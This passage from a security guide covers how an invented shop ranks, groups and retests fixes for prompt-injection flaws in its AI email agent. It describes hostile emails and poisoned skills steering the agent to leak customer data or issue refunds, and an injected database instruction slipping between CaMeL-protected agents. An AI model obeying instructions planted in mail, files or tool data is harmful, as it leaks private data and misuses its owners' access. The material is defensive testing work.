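Exposure depends on how many people can attempt an attack and how often. Anyone can email the shop's agent at any hour. Only someone who controls the reporting skill's web page can exploit F3, and only when the agent prepares a monthly report.

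The effort of a repair includes the extra work it causes afterwards. In the Slack case, the user could have stopped the attack by withdrawing the agent's standing permission to run shell commands, but would then have had to approve many unrelated commands too. Gandhi and colleagues' scanner compared eight other Slack skills as possible replacements. One was incompatible with the user's agent, four didn't require approval before sending, and two only instructed the agent to ask, which an injected instruction could override. The remaining skill used a separate tool with its own approval setting, so the user could require approval for Slack messages alone.

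Many repairs take less work than that. For 17 of the study's 55 confirmed findings, the scanner recommended changing only the skill's written instructions.

Restricting an agent's autonomy or tools can lower risk more than patching individual flaws. OWASP says this is the case when the agent's capabilities, rather than the underlying flaw, account for most of an AIVSS score. Restricting a mail tool, for example, also limits attacks that nobody has found yet.

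The owner may need one repair in place before they can check another. A repair may also lower the severity of another finding, as repairing F5 would for F1, so the auditor should rate the remaining findings again after each major repair.

Every finding then needs one of the four decisions OWASP lists: mitigate the risk, transfer it, accept it, or avoid it by changing the agent's design or dropping a function. Accepting a risk should be as deliberate as fixing it. The entry should name a person with the authority to accept the risk, and give the reason and the date or event that will trigger a review, so that people can later tell an accepted risk from a forgotten one.

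### SSVC: an action instead of a score

Some security teams replace scores with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The assessor answers a short series of questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action. CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, develops the method.

CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains that SSVC rates the risk to a particular organisation, not how bad a flaw is technically or how likely an exploit is. For example, a company's product may include a flawed component from another supplier. The supplier probably wants everyone to install the patch as quickly as possible, but the company may reasonably take its time if the flaw puts its own product at little risk.

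Organisations can use different decision trees. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has one for government bodies and critical infrastructure. Newman's *What Is SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization)?* lists its outcomes as Track, Track*, Attend and Act. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* refers organisations with other missions to other trees, so an online shop shouldn't simply copy CISA's.

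A version for AI agents exists only as a draft. CERT/CC's *AIVSS* applies SSVC to OWASP's scoring system and asks three questions:

- Is there no known exploit, a public or well-known one, or active exploitation?
- Is the agent a "copilot" under close human oversight, a "specialist" with autonomy in one domain, or a "prime mover" with broad autonomy?
- Would the impact be contained, significant or critical for the organisation?

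There are 27 combinations, each with one of SSVC's original outcomes: defer, scheduled (regular maintenance), out-of-cycle (sooner than that) or immediate. For a specialist agent, the outcomes are:

| Exploitation | Contained | Significant | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None known | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Public or well-known method | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Active | Out-of-cycle | Immediate | Immediate |

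The table is easy to use, but it may not separate findings much better than AIVSS scores do. Only one of its 27 combinations of answers leads to "defer", and 19 lead to action sooner than regular maintenance. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* also says that an organisation should assess the agent's level once for the whole system, not for each finding. So only the answers on exploitation and impact can change how findings for the same agent are ranked.

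The draft derives the agent's level from its power to act, its environment and its predictability. The shop's agent acts with little supervision, uses a limited range of outside signals and leaves no record of its tool calls. If the shop rates these as "high leverage", "connected" and "opaque", the agent counts as a prime mover, although the draft defines a prime mover as something much more powerful that interacts with critical infrastructure. If the agent kept good logs, it would count as a specialist instead. The action for F2, the small refunds, would then drop from out-of-cycle to scheduled, assuming the impact is contained and the method of attack is well known.

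*AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft* (ahouseholder, 2025) isn't ready for use in company policy. It dates from November 2025, CERT/CC had not merged it into the project by June 2026, and its introduction is still a placeholder.

### An order for the invented shop

Before any permanent repair, the shop contains F1. The agent keeps drafting replies, but staff check each draft and its recipient before sending it. This follows Meta's rule, but only as a temporary measure, since people who approve hundreds of drafts a day are likely to stop reading them. The shop then works through the findings in this order, with invented estimates of the effort:

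| Order | Finding | Tier | Effort | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F7: the prompt tells the agent to follow instructions in mail | High | Ten minutes | Fix today |
| 2 | F8: no record of tool calls | Medium | One day | Fix by tomorrow |
| 3 | F1: mail can make the agent send data anywhere | Critical | Two days | Fix this week |
| 4 | F3: the reporting skill fetches remote instructions | High | One hour | Fix this week |
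| 5 | F4: the database key is in the reporting skill | High | Half a day | Fix this week |
| 6 | F5: the order lookup can read every record | High | Two weeks | Start this week, finish this month |
| 7 | F2: small refunds need no approval | Medium | None for now | Accept for 90 days |
| 8 | F6: the charting package is unpinned | Low | Ten minutes | Fix at the next change to the skill |

F7 comes first because deleting one line takes almost no time and makes every attack by email harder.

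F8 is rated only Medium, but it comes before the permanent repair of F1 because the shop needs the log to check that repair. Suppose the shop restricts the mail tool and sends the agent a hostile test email, and no data leaves. Without a log, the shop can't tell whether the tool blocked the recipient or the model didn't try to send anything this time. Each day of delay also adds a day that the shop will never be able to investigate, because a log doesn't cover events from before it was turned on.

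F3, which the auditor had raised from Medium to High, ranks ahead of F4 and F5 because it opens a second path to the kind of leak that makes F1 Critical. When the agent prepares a monthly report, it has the remote instructions, the database key and an outbound channel in the same session, even if it reads no customer mail. Fixing F7 doesn't affect this path. Restricting the mail tool may not close it either, because the skill also needs web access to fetch its layout rules. Copying those rules into the skill's folder would take the shop an hour and remove the untrusted text.

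The key in F4 needs replacing as well as moving. F5 takes longest because the shop first needs a way to verify customers' identities, so work on it has to start before the smaller repairs are finished.

The shop's manager accepts F2 for 90 days, provided that someone compares the new log with actual returns every week. With the $200 daily limit, an attacker could take at most $1,400 between checks. The acceptance ends early if anyone raises the limit or the weekly checks stop.

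F6 carries the least risk, but pinning the package takes very little time, so the developer may as well do it while editing the reporting skill for F3.

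## Grouping fixes so that each can be scoped and tested

The shop's order of repair lists each finding as a separate job, but some jobs overlap. For example, F3 and F6 both need changes to the reporting skill. F1, on the other hand, needs changes in two places. The shop therefore sorts its repairs into fix groups, each a set of changes that it scopes, releases and tests together.

### Four ways to group repairs

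| Group by | One of the shop's groups | Useful for | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity tier | F3, F4, F5 and F7 (all High) | Setting deadlines | The repairs have little else in common |
| File or skill | F3, F4 and F6 (all in the reporting skill) | Editing and reviewing code | An attack path can cross several files |
| Cause | F1, F2 and F7 (hostile mail steers the model) | Merging duplicates | The owner may be unable to remove the cause |
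| Control | F1 and F2 (limits on mail and refunds) | Testing | One finding may need several controls |

Severity tiers are a poor way to group fixes. To release the four High fixes together, the shop would have to edit a skill, replace a database key, build an identity check and delete a line from the prompt. F7 takes ten minutes to fix, but its release would have to wait two weeks for F5, and no single test would cover all four fixes. If the new order lookup failed and the shop undid the release, it would also restore the prompt line instructing the agent to follow instructions in customer mail. Tiers also change during the work, since fixing F5 lowers the rating of F1.

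Grouping fixes by file suits the developer, but it doesn't fit the leak in F1, which passes through the prompt, the order lookup and the mail tool. Grouping by cause works if the owner can change the cause. Half the shop's findings occur because the model can't separate instructions from data, which the shop can't fix.

A control is a mechanism that prevents, limits or records an action, such as a recipient check in the mail tool. Grouping fixes by control is usually the best choice, because the change and the test concern the same mechanism. It fails when the control is only a category, such as "human approval", which could cover refunds, outgoing mail and skill updates that three different people might approve in three systems. It also fails when data can leave by a route the control doesn't cover. A recipient check in the mail tool doesn't stop the reporting skill from sending data in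 web requests, so it would be false to describe that group's result as "no data leaves".

### What makes a group independent

A group is independent if it meets four conditions:

- One person owns it and can approve its release.
- It changes a bounded set of files or permissions, which the owner lists in advance.
- It has one observable property that a tester can check.
- The owner can undo it without undoing another group.

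"The mail tool refuses every recipient except the customer who wrote in" is a much better property to test than "the agent resists prompt injection", which no number of tests can establish. A tester can call the mail tool directly, without the model, and should get the same answer every time.

Restoring the old state is not always the right way to undo a change. If a new database key causes trouble, the owner should issue another one and leave the exposed key cancelled. If the recipient check blocks legitimate replies, the shop can go back to having staff approve each draft while a developer corrects the check. Writing down this fallback before the release helps, because someone dealing with angry customers may otherwise switch the check off.

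### Rewording the prompt and marking untrusted text

Kinds of fix differ in what they guarantee and in how much they reduce the agent's usefulness. *AgentSys* (2026), which introduces a defence of the same name, compares several of them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work.

| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
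|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the task after the untrusted text | 63.2% | 14.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks or encodes the untrusted text | 59.9% | 35.2% |
| Tool filter | Disables tools the task doesn't need | 61.5% | 8.3% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against a policy | 63.4% | 7.2% |
| CaMeL | Separates planning from reading | 30.0% | 0% |
| AgentSys | Gives untrusted text to short-lived worker agents | 64.4% | 0.8% |

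All the results come from testing one standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. The researchers were also comparing their own system with its competitors. The table is better evidence of the rough differences between kinds of fixes than of how well any of them would work today.

Changing the prompt takes minutes and only slightly reduces the number of tasks the agent completes, but it doesn't guarantee protection. Sandwiching halved the attacks' success rate, while spotlighting slightly raised it. Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 100% of attack attempts got past a combination of two training-based defences, and attacks got past 12 other defences about as easily.

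Newer models resist more attacks, though none is immune. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest in which attackers made 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%.

The shop's fix for F7 is more reliable than most prompt changes because it deletes an instruction instead of adding one. With that line gone, the prompt contains no instruction to obey customers' mail. Markers around the mail are still worth trying, but the shop should measure their effect because they could make things worse.

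### Narrowing tools and credentials

If an agent's tools can't perform an action, no wording will make the agent perform it. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents' tools, recommends treating the model as an untrusted planner. The developer gives the agent only the tools it needs, limits each tool's access to files, networks and accounts, and rejects any call that doesn't match a strict format. An attacker who controls the agent's plan is still confined to those limits. The review also recommends caps on the rate and total cost of actions, and the shop's daily refund limit is one such cap.

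Limits can apply to the whole agent or to one task. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives an example of each: an agent should never touch data its user has no permission to access, and during a given task it should use only the tools and data that the task requires. F5 needs a per-task limit. The shop's agent is allowed to read any customer's order, but while it answers one customer it should be able to read only hers. The program can enforce this by passing the verified customer's number directly to the database, instead of letting the model choose whose records to open.

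Restricting an agent's tools doesn't stop an attacker from misusing the access that remains. In the AgentDojo results, 8.3% of attacks succeeded despite the tool filter. An attack can still work if it needs only the tools that the task needs. For example, an agent that pays refunds must have a refund tool, which an attacker could misuse.

The downside depends on how tight the limits are. Progent's policies barely reduce performance on AgentDojo, while *Bounded Agents* reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points in live tests of its own permission checks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the shop, the main downsides are the developer's two weeks of work on identity checks and some inconvenience for customers, who will have to prove who they are.

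### Approval for irreversible actions

Approval can stop any attack that the reviewer recognises, but every request adds to the reviewer's work. In tests by Kolluri and colleagues on AgentDojo, an agent that asked for approval before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on the tasks it completed, averaged over five runs with o3-mini. When the researchers labelled data as trusted or untrusted and asked for approval only when a call broke a rule about those labels, the number fell to 32.4 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Also hiding untrusted text from the planning model cut it to 18.8.

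These figures measure the reviewers' workload but not their accuracy, because the researchers assumed that a reviewer would stop every attack. Real reviewers miss some attacks, and Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that even a vigilant user could approve an email with private data hidden in non-printing characters.

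A reviewer can also approve a piece of text instead of each action. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten jobs. If the user endorses the email as trustworthy, the agent can do all ten without further approval. This is reasonable for a colleague's to-do list, but it seems unwise for mail from strangers, because a hidden sentence that the reviewer overlooks would have the same authority as the rest.

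An approval should cover only the action that the reviewer saw. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to the exact call, including its recipient and content, and the approval expires once the agent has made that call. In the shop, a manager who approves $20 for one order would have to approve the next order separately. The screen should show the order, the amount and the receiving account, taken from the payment system rather than the agent's summary.

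### Limiting outbound destinations

*SoK* recommends blocking all outbound connections by default and allowing only listed destinations. This stops data from going anywhere else, regardless of the model's output. It does little to limit an agent with a few known correspondents, but it severely limits one that has to browse the web.

A list of allowed recipients doesn't limit what data each one can receive. If the shop's mail tool can write only to the customer who wrote in, an attacker can still write in as a customer and have someone else's order details sent to himself.

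Kolluri and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which the agent can send a message only if every recipient is permitted to read all the data in it. The system labels each document with its permitted readers, and anything the agent derives from several documents can be read only by people permitted to read all of them. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may receive a summary of both. Under this rule the attacker couldn't receive someone else's order, and no customer could receive the monthly report. The shop would first have to label its data correctly, which takes much more work than making a list of addresses.

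The check also has to include the data that a call is about to read. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A check based on what the agent has read so far would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet.

### Pinning and reviewing skills

Pinning guarantees that an agent runs the version of a skill that someone reviewed, but not that this version is safe. It also blocks security updates until someone reviews the new version. OWASP recommends pinning the hashes of each installed skill and its packages, and raising an alert if any file changes. It also recommends scanning the packages that those packages depend on, since an attacker can put harmful code there and leave the skill itself clean.

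For companies, OWASP suggests an internal copy of approved skills and a sign-off before any update reaches a live agent. It advises treating a project's settings files as executable code. (Developers should take each hash from the package index. The two sample hashes in OWASP's guide have 67 characters, but a SHA-256 hash has 64.)

OWASP says no single control is enough. In the shop's case, pinning the charting package wouldn't help if the skill still downloaded its layout rules every month, so F3 and F6 belong in the same group.

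### Separating reading from acting

The most thorough fix is to redesign the agent so that the part that reads untrusted text can't determine the agent's next action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. None of the six stops every kind of manipulation.

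| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
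| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the text, and the planning model handles the answers without seeing them | Falsify an answer |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

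CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts, which work together as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside data, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, such as an address in an email, a second model with no tools extracts it.
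4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, tagged with restrictions on its use. The planning model never sees the value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the developer's policies. One policy might allow a calendar event only if all the attendees are trusted.

An instruction in an email therefore can't add a step to the program. It can still corrupt the data passing through existing steps, so CaMeL needs the policies as well as the separation.

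CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack in the *AgentSys* comparison but completed only 30.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% for the undefended agent. Kolluri and colleagues say that defences of this type reduced task completion by up to 30% in earlier studies. They consider such comparisons unfair because the protected agent has to work without any approvals, while the ordinary agent takes actions that would require permission in a real product. When they allowed neither kind of agent any approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks with o3-mini. FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, completed 50.1%, and their own Prudentia, which also gives the planning model the rules, completed 59.1%.

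The relevant figure depends on how the owner would otherwise run the agent. If staff would approve every consequential action, separation saves them work. If the agent would run unsupervised, separation makes it more secure but means it completes fewer tasks.

Some tasks don't fit the design because the agent has to read something before it knows what to do. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that most defences can't support such tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model has to write out every likely branch in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. The adapted agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, but an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could still steer it down a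 harmful branch.

Other systems from 2026 try to defend the agent without making it much less useful. *AgentSys* has each worker return only the fields the main agent requested, and its agent completed slightly more tasks than the undefended one. *ATrust* reports cutting successful attacks from 50.2% to 3.6%, with a loss of only 1.67% in ordinary use. Its undefended agent used the same model as the one in the *AgentSys* table but fell for far more attacks, so the two tests aren't comparable. Kravchenko and colleagues, whose corresponding author works for the vendor Archestra, let an ordinary agent read risky text in a temporary branch and then discard the branch. They observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, and the agent completed between 64% and 91% of its tasks.

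These results don't justify rebuilding the shop's agent around CaMeL, which assumes that the person giving the task is trustworthy. Each of the shop's tasks starts with a stranger's email, so an attacker can control the plan if the planning model treats that email as the request.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the action selector and context minimisation for a customer-service chatbot, and the action selector suits the shop well. A model without tools could sort each email into one of a few types, such as "where is my order?" or "refund request", and extract the order number. Ordinary code would then check the customer's identity and carry out the fixed steps for that type. A hostile email could cause the model to choose the wrong type, but it couldn't trigger an action outside the fixed steps. The agent would be less flexible, and staff would have to handle unusual requests.

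### When protected parts fail together

Parts that were fixed separately can still be unsafe together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and the researchers hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

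The first two agents handled the instruction safely as data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats every request from the coordinator as trusted. The messaging agent's planning model read the hidden instruction, added a step to its program and sent the email.

On the researchers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with a version that keeps untrusted data separate when agents pass work to each other. Few attacks succeeded with CaMeL in each agent, but an attacker who knew about the gap between agents could target it. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's data policies. A list of allowed recipients in the mail tool would have blocked this email whatever caused it, which is a good reason to have one group of fixes that doesn't depend on any model.

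When an owner has several groups of fixes, each group needs its own test. Once all the fixes are in place, someone also has to test the whole path from the hostile text to the harm.

### When to restrict the agent instead of patching it

When an agent's capabilities account for most of a finding's AIVSS score, OWASP advises restricting the agent. The owner can limit its autonomy and tools, shorten its memory, or add human oversight. OWASP's example is the goal manipulation scenario, in which a base score of 2.1 rises to a final score of 7.1.

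Under the formula, halving the base score in that scenario would lower the result only from 7.1 to 6.7, because the agent's capabilities would add back most of the lost points. Halving the factor sum would lower it to 4.6. OWASP's matrix of factors helps the owner decide what to restrict. For tool misuse, for example, it lists autonomy, tools and natural language as the most influential factors.

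The advice doesn't imply that owners should leave the agent unrestricted when the uplift is small. Even for an agent with the maximum factor sum, the uplift can exceed the base only if the base is below about 4.9. For the shop's agent, the base must be below about 3.7. F2 has a base of 5.3 and an uplift of 2.7, so the advice doesn't apply to it, yet the daily limit keeps it tolerable. The worst findings start with a high base, which leaves little room for uplift, but restricting tools may still be the best repair for them.

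### The shop's five groups

The shop groups its fixes mainly by control and splits F1 in two. In F1a, the mail tool accepts any recipient. In F1b, the model can treat customer mail as instructions.

| Group | Owner | Property to test | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound mail and refunds (F1a, F2) | Developer of the mail and payment tools | The agent can write only to the customer who wrote in, and refunds stop at $200 a day | Staff approve each reply and refund |
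| Prompt and input handling (F1b, F7) | Author of the prompt | Customer mail appears only inside its markers, and no line tells the agent to obey it | Restore the old layout without the deleted line |
| Skill supply (F3, F6) | Maintainer of the reporting skill | All files and packages match approved hashes, and the skill fetches no instructions | Staff prepare the monthly report by hand |
| Credentials and data access (F4, F5) | Database administrator | Each login reads only what its task needs, and the old key no longer works | Issue another key, and have staff look up orders |
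| Logging (F8) | Operations staff | Every tool call appears in a log that the agent can't change | Switch to a simpler log outside the agent |

F1 belongs to two groups because it describes a whole attack path, from the hostile email to the outgoing message, and different people fix each end. The shop can confirm by testing that the mail tool refuses other recipients, but not that the model will never follow a hostile email. It can therefore reduce the risk from F1b but will have to accept what remains.

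F1a keeps the Critical rating until the recipient check works. Even then, replies could leak other customers' orders until the shop fixes F5. The shop should therefore keep the original F1 as a parent entry and close it only when F1a and F5 have both passed their tests.

Two of the groups don't fully meet the four conditions. The first covers two tools, so it has two properties. This causes little trouble for now, because the shop has accepted F2 for 90 days and only needs to confirm that the refund limit holds. If the shop later changes how refunds work, it should put refunds in their own group.

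The credentials fixes belong in two groups, one for replacing the key and one for the new order lookup. One person should plan both because they both limit who can read the order database, but replacing the key shouldn't wait for the new lookup.

The reporting script also belongs to two groups, because the maintainer has to remove the old key from it and pin the package. If the maintainer later undoes the skill repairs by restoring an old copy of the folder, the old key will come back too. If the administrator has cancelled that key, the monthly report will fail, but nobody will be able to use the key to read the orders.

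## Testing a fix and closing a finding

A single test can confirm some repairs. Once the example shop cancels its old database key, every login with that key will fail. Other repairs only make the model less likely to obey hostile text, so the same malicious email can fail 30 times and work on the 31st. If an audit report marks both kinds of repair as "fixed and retested", the owner can't tell which attack is no longer possible and which may have failed by chance during the retest.

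### Fixes that ordinary code enforces

Most of the shop's findings have a test with a definite answer:

| Finding | Test | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| F1a: the mail tool accepts any recipient | Call the tool directly with a stranger's address | The tool refuses |
| F2: small refunds need no approval | Request eleven $20 refunds in one day | The service pays ten and refuses the eleventh |
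| F3 and F6: remote instructions, unpinned package | Change one character in a test copy of the skill, and record its network traffic | The altered copy doesn't load, and the approved one fetches no instructions |
| F4: exposed database key | Log in with the old key | The database rejects it |
| F5: lookup reads every record | Ask for another customer's order while serving the first | The lookup returns nothing |
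| F7: the prompt says to obey mail | Search the full prompt that the program sends | The line is gone |
| F8: no record of tool calls | Make ten known calls, then read the log | All ten appear, and the agent's login can't alter them |
| F1b: the model can treat mail as instructions | Repeated trials | The success rate stays below an agreed limit |

Only F1b needs statistics. F7 is partly statistical, because the tester can confirm that the line is gone but not how much removing it helped.

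One run per case is enough when code makes the decision, but the tester has to choose the cases well. A recipient check might examine the main address and ignore the copy fields, or accept any address that contains the customer's. The refund limit needs a test with simultaneous requests. Suppose the service has paid nine refunds totaling $180, and two more requests arrive at once. If each request reads the total before the other updates it, the service pays both and the day ends at $220. The tester should use the agent's login for these calls, since an administrator's login may have different limits.

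### Fixes that change the odds

For F1b, suppose a hostile email succeeds with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/*n*

If the true rate were any higher, a clean series of that length would turn up less than 5% of the time.

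| Clean runs | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

An attack that fails in ten test runs could still succeed one time in four, and ten runs is probably more than most people would do by hand.

The bound applies to one attack on one version of the model, with the same prompt and tools. It also assumes independent runs, so each run needs a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones, and the test program must not return a stored answer. If a tester runs ten wordings of an attack 30 times each and none succeeds, the 300 runs support a success rate below 1% for the average of the ten, but the bound for each wording alone is about 10%.

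The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance. If the plan allows one successful attack, the tester needs 93 runs instead of 59 to support a claim that the attack's success rate is below 5%. A developer who rewords the prompt and starts again after every failure will pass eventually, even if the rewording does nothing. If the true rate is 5%, the chance that at least one of ten 59-run series has no successful attacks is about 39%.

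Even 299 clean runs are weak support for closing a Critical finding, because the attack could still succeed 1% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate would have to be about 0.05%, and supporting a rate that low takes about 5,840 clean runs.

The main limit of repeated runs is that they all test a single email, and the attacker can write a different one. Money is a smaller obstacle. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a run that reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs 12 cents, so 299 runs cost about $36 and 5,840 cost about $700.

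### How repetition raises measured success

Early tests of agents often tried each attack only once, which can understate how often attacks succeed. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed this in January 2025. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, testers used hostile text to try to make an agent perform five tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times.

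The average success rate after 25 attempts was only 80% because some attacks work nearly always and others hardly ever. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately because both success rates and harm vary so much. In its tests, the script download often succeeded and could enable further attacks, while the file theft rarely worked but would have done far more harm than a stray email.

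A later test shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results for that model, which Anthropic has since replaced. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached 99% after 100 attempts.

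The best models of 2026 do much better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Gray Swan results from the system card that Anthropic published with Opus 5 in July. Gray Swan has since launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. The last three rows come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

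| Model | Published in | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | System card | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | System card | | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | System card | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | System card | | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | System card | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | System card | | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tracker | | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Tracker | | 2.5% |
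| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Tracker | | 94.3% |

The card and the tracker may not be directly comparable. In the tracker, Anthropic's models rank just behind Gemini 4 Argon, although Opus 5's 2.0% in the card is lower than Argon's 2.3%. Gray Swan may have changed its attacks between the two, or the tracker may cover different Anthropic models.

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol obeyed 2.87% of indirect attacks, also in OpenAI's tests. TechRepublic cautions that such percentages measure how often attacks succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a live product.

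Attack success depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without extra safeguards and 2.09% with them. On the same measure, Digital Applied (2026) reports 0.41% for Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario.

Anthropic had professional testers attack Opus 4.8 as a browser agent in 129 web environments, ten times in each. It published both the share of attempts that worked and the share of environments in which at least one did. The second figure can be ten times the first. If 13 environments each had one success, that would be 1% of attempts but 10% of environments. The share of environments is closer to what an owner wants to know, because an attacker needs only one success.

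The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. By the formula above, this supports a claim that at most 2.3% of similar scenarios are vulnerable. That is a very good result, but it doesn't quite show that the problem is solved, as the headline suggests it may be.

A low rate can also mean that the attacks were weak. The security vendor PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% attack success rate for the same model contradicts this, but both results are a reason to doubt any test in which no attack on Carbon succeeds. Attacks adapted to a particular defence generally succeed more often than a fixed set of test attacks.

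The shop can use these figures to choose a model, but not to close F1b, because none of the tests used the shop's prompt, tools or customer mail.

### Testing outbound mail and refunds

The tests for this group run on a copy of the agent with invented customers, mailboxes the tester owns, and a payment service that moves no real money. The copy uses the same model version and settings as the live agent.

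The tester first replays the original hostile email against the unrepaired agent and records how often it gets data out, for example in six of 20 runs. Without this step, a clean result after the repair would be hard to interpret, because the email might have stopped working for some other reason.

The tester replays the attack on the repaired agent and counts how often the model tries to send a message to an outside address and how often one is actually sent. If the model tries in six runs and the tool refuses all six, the recipient check has stopped a real attack. If the model never tries, the replay hasn't tested the check, and the direct calls to the tool are the only evidence that it works. The tester has to get these counts from the log, the mailboxes and the payment records, because a hijacked agent can send the data and still write the customer a normal reply.

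The tester next tries variants of the original attack, each changing one thing. The tester might reword the email, translate it, move the instruction into a delivery note or ask for a refund instead of data. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told reporters that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions. A set of short, polite requests would therefore be too easy a test.

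The developer shouldn't see all of the variants before the test, or the fix may work only on those. To avoid a similar problem, CAISI's testers developed their attacks on some of the agent's tasks and measured success on others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that had worked against more resistant models were particularly likely to work against weaker ones too, but the reverse wasn't true. A variant that has worked against a strong model is therefore a better test than several that have worked only against a weak one.

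The tester also has to check that the agent still does its job, because a mail tool that refuses every message would pass all the security tests. The shop could pick 59 ordinary past emails at random and run them through both the old and the new agent. If the new one wrongly refuses none of them, the formula supports a failure rate below 5% for similar mail. A random sample may miss unusual cases, so the tester adds some by hand, such as a customer who copies in her husband or a refund of exactly $20.

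The last tests look for interactions with the other fix groups:

| Run | Other groups | What the run can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Off, except logging | Whether the recipient check and refund limit hold by themselves |
| Together | On | Whether the repairs interfere with each other |
| One at a time, if the second run fails | On singly | Which repair causes the failure |

The first run restores the old prompt line telling the agent to obey customer mail and lets the lookup read every order. The recipient check should still refuse every outside address. Without this run, the prompt repairs can hide a broken check, because if the model rarely obeys hostile mail, it rarely tries a forbidden address, and nobody notices that the tool would have accepted it.

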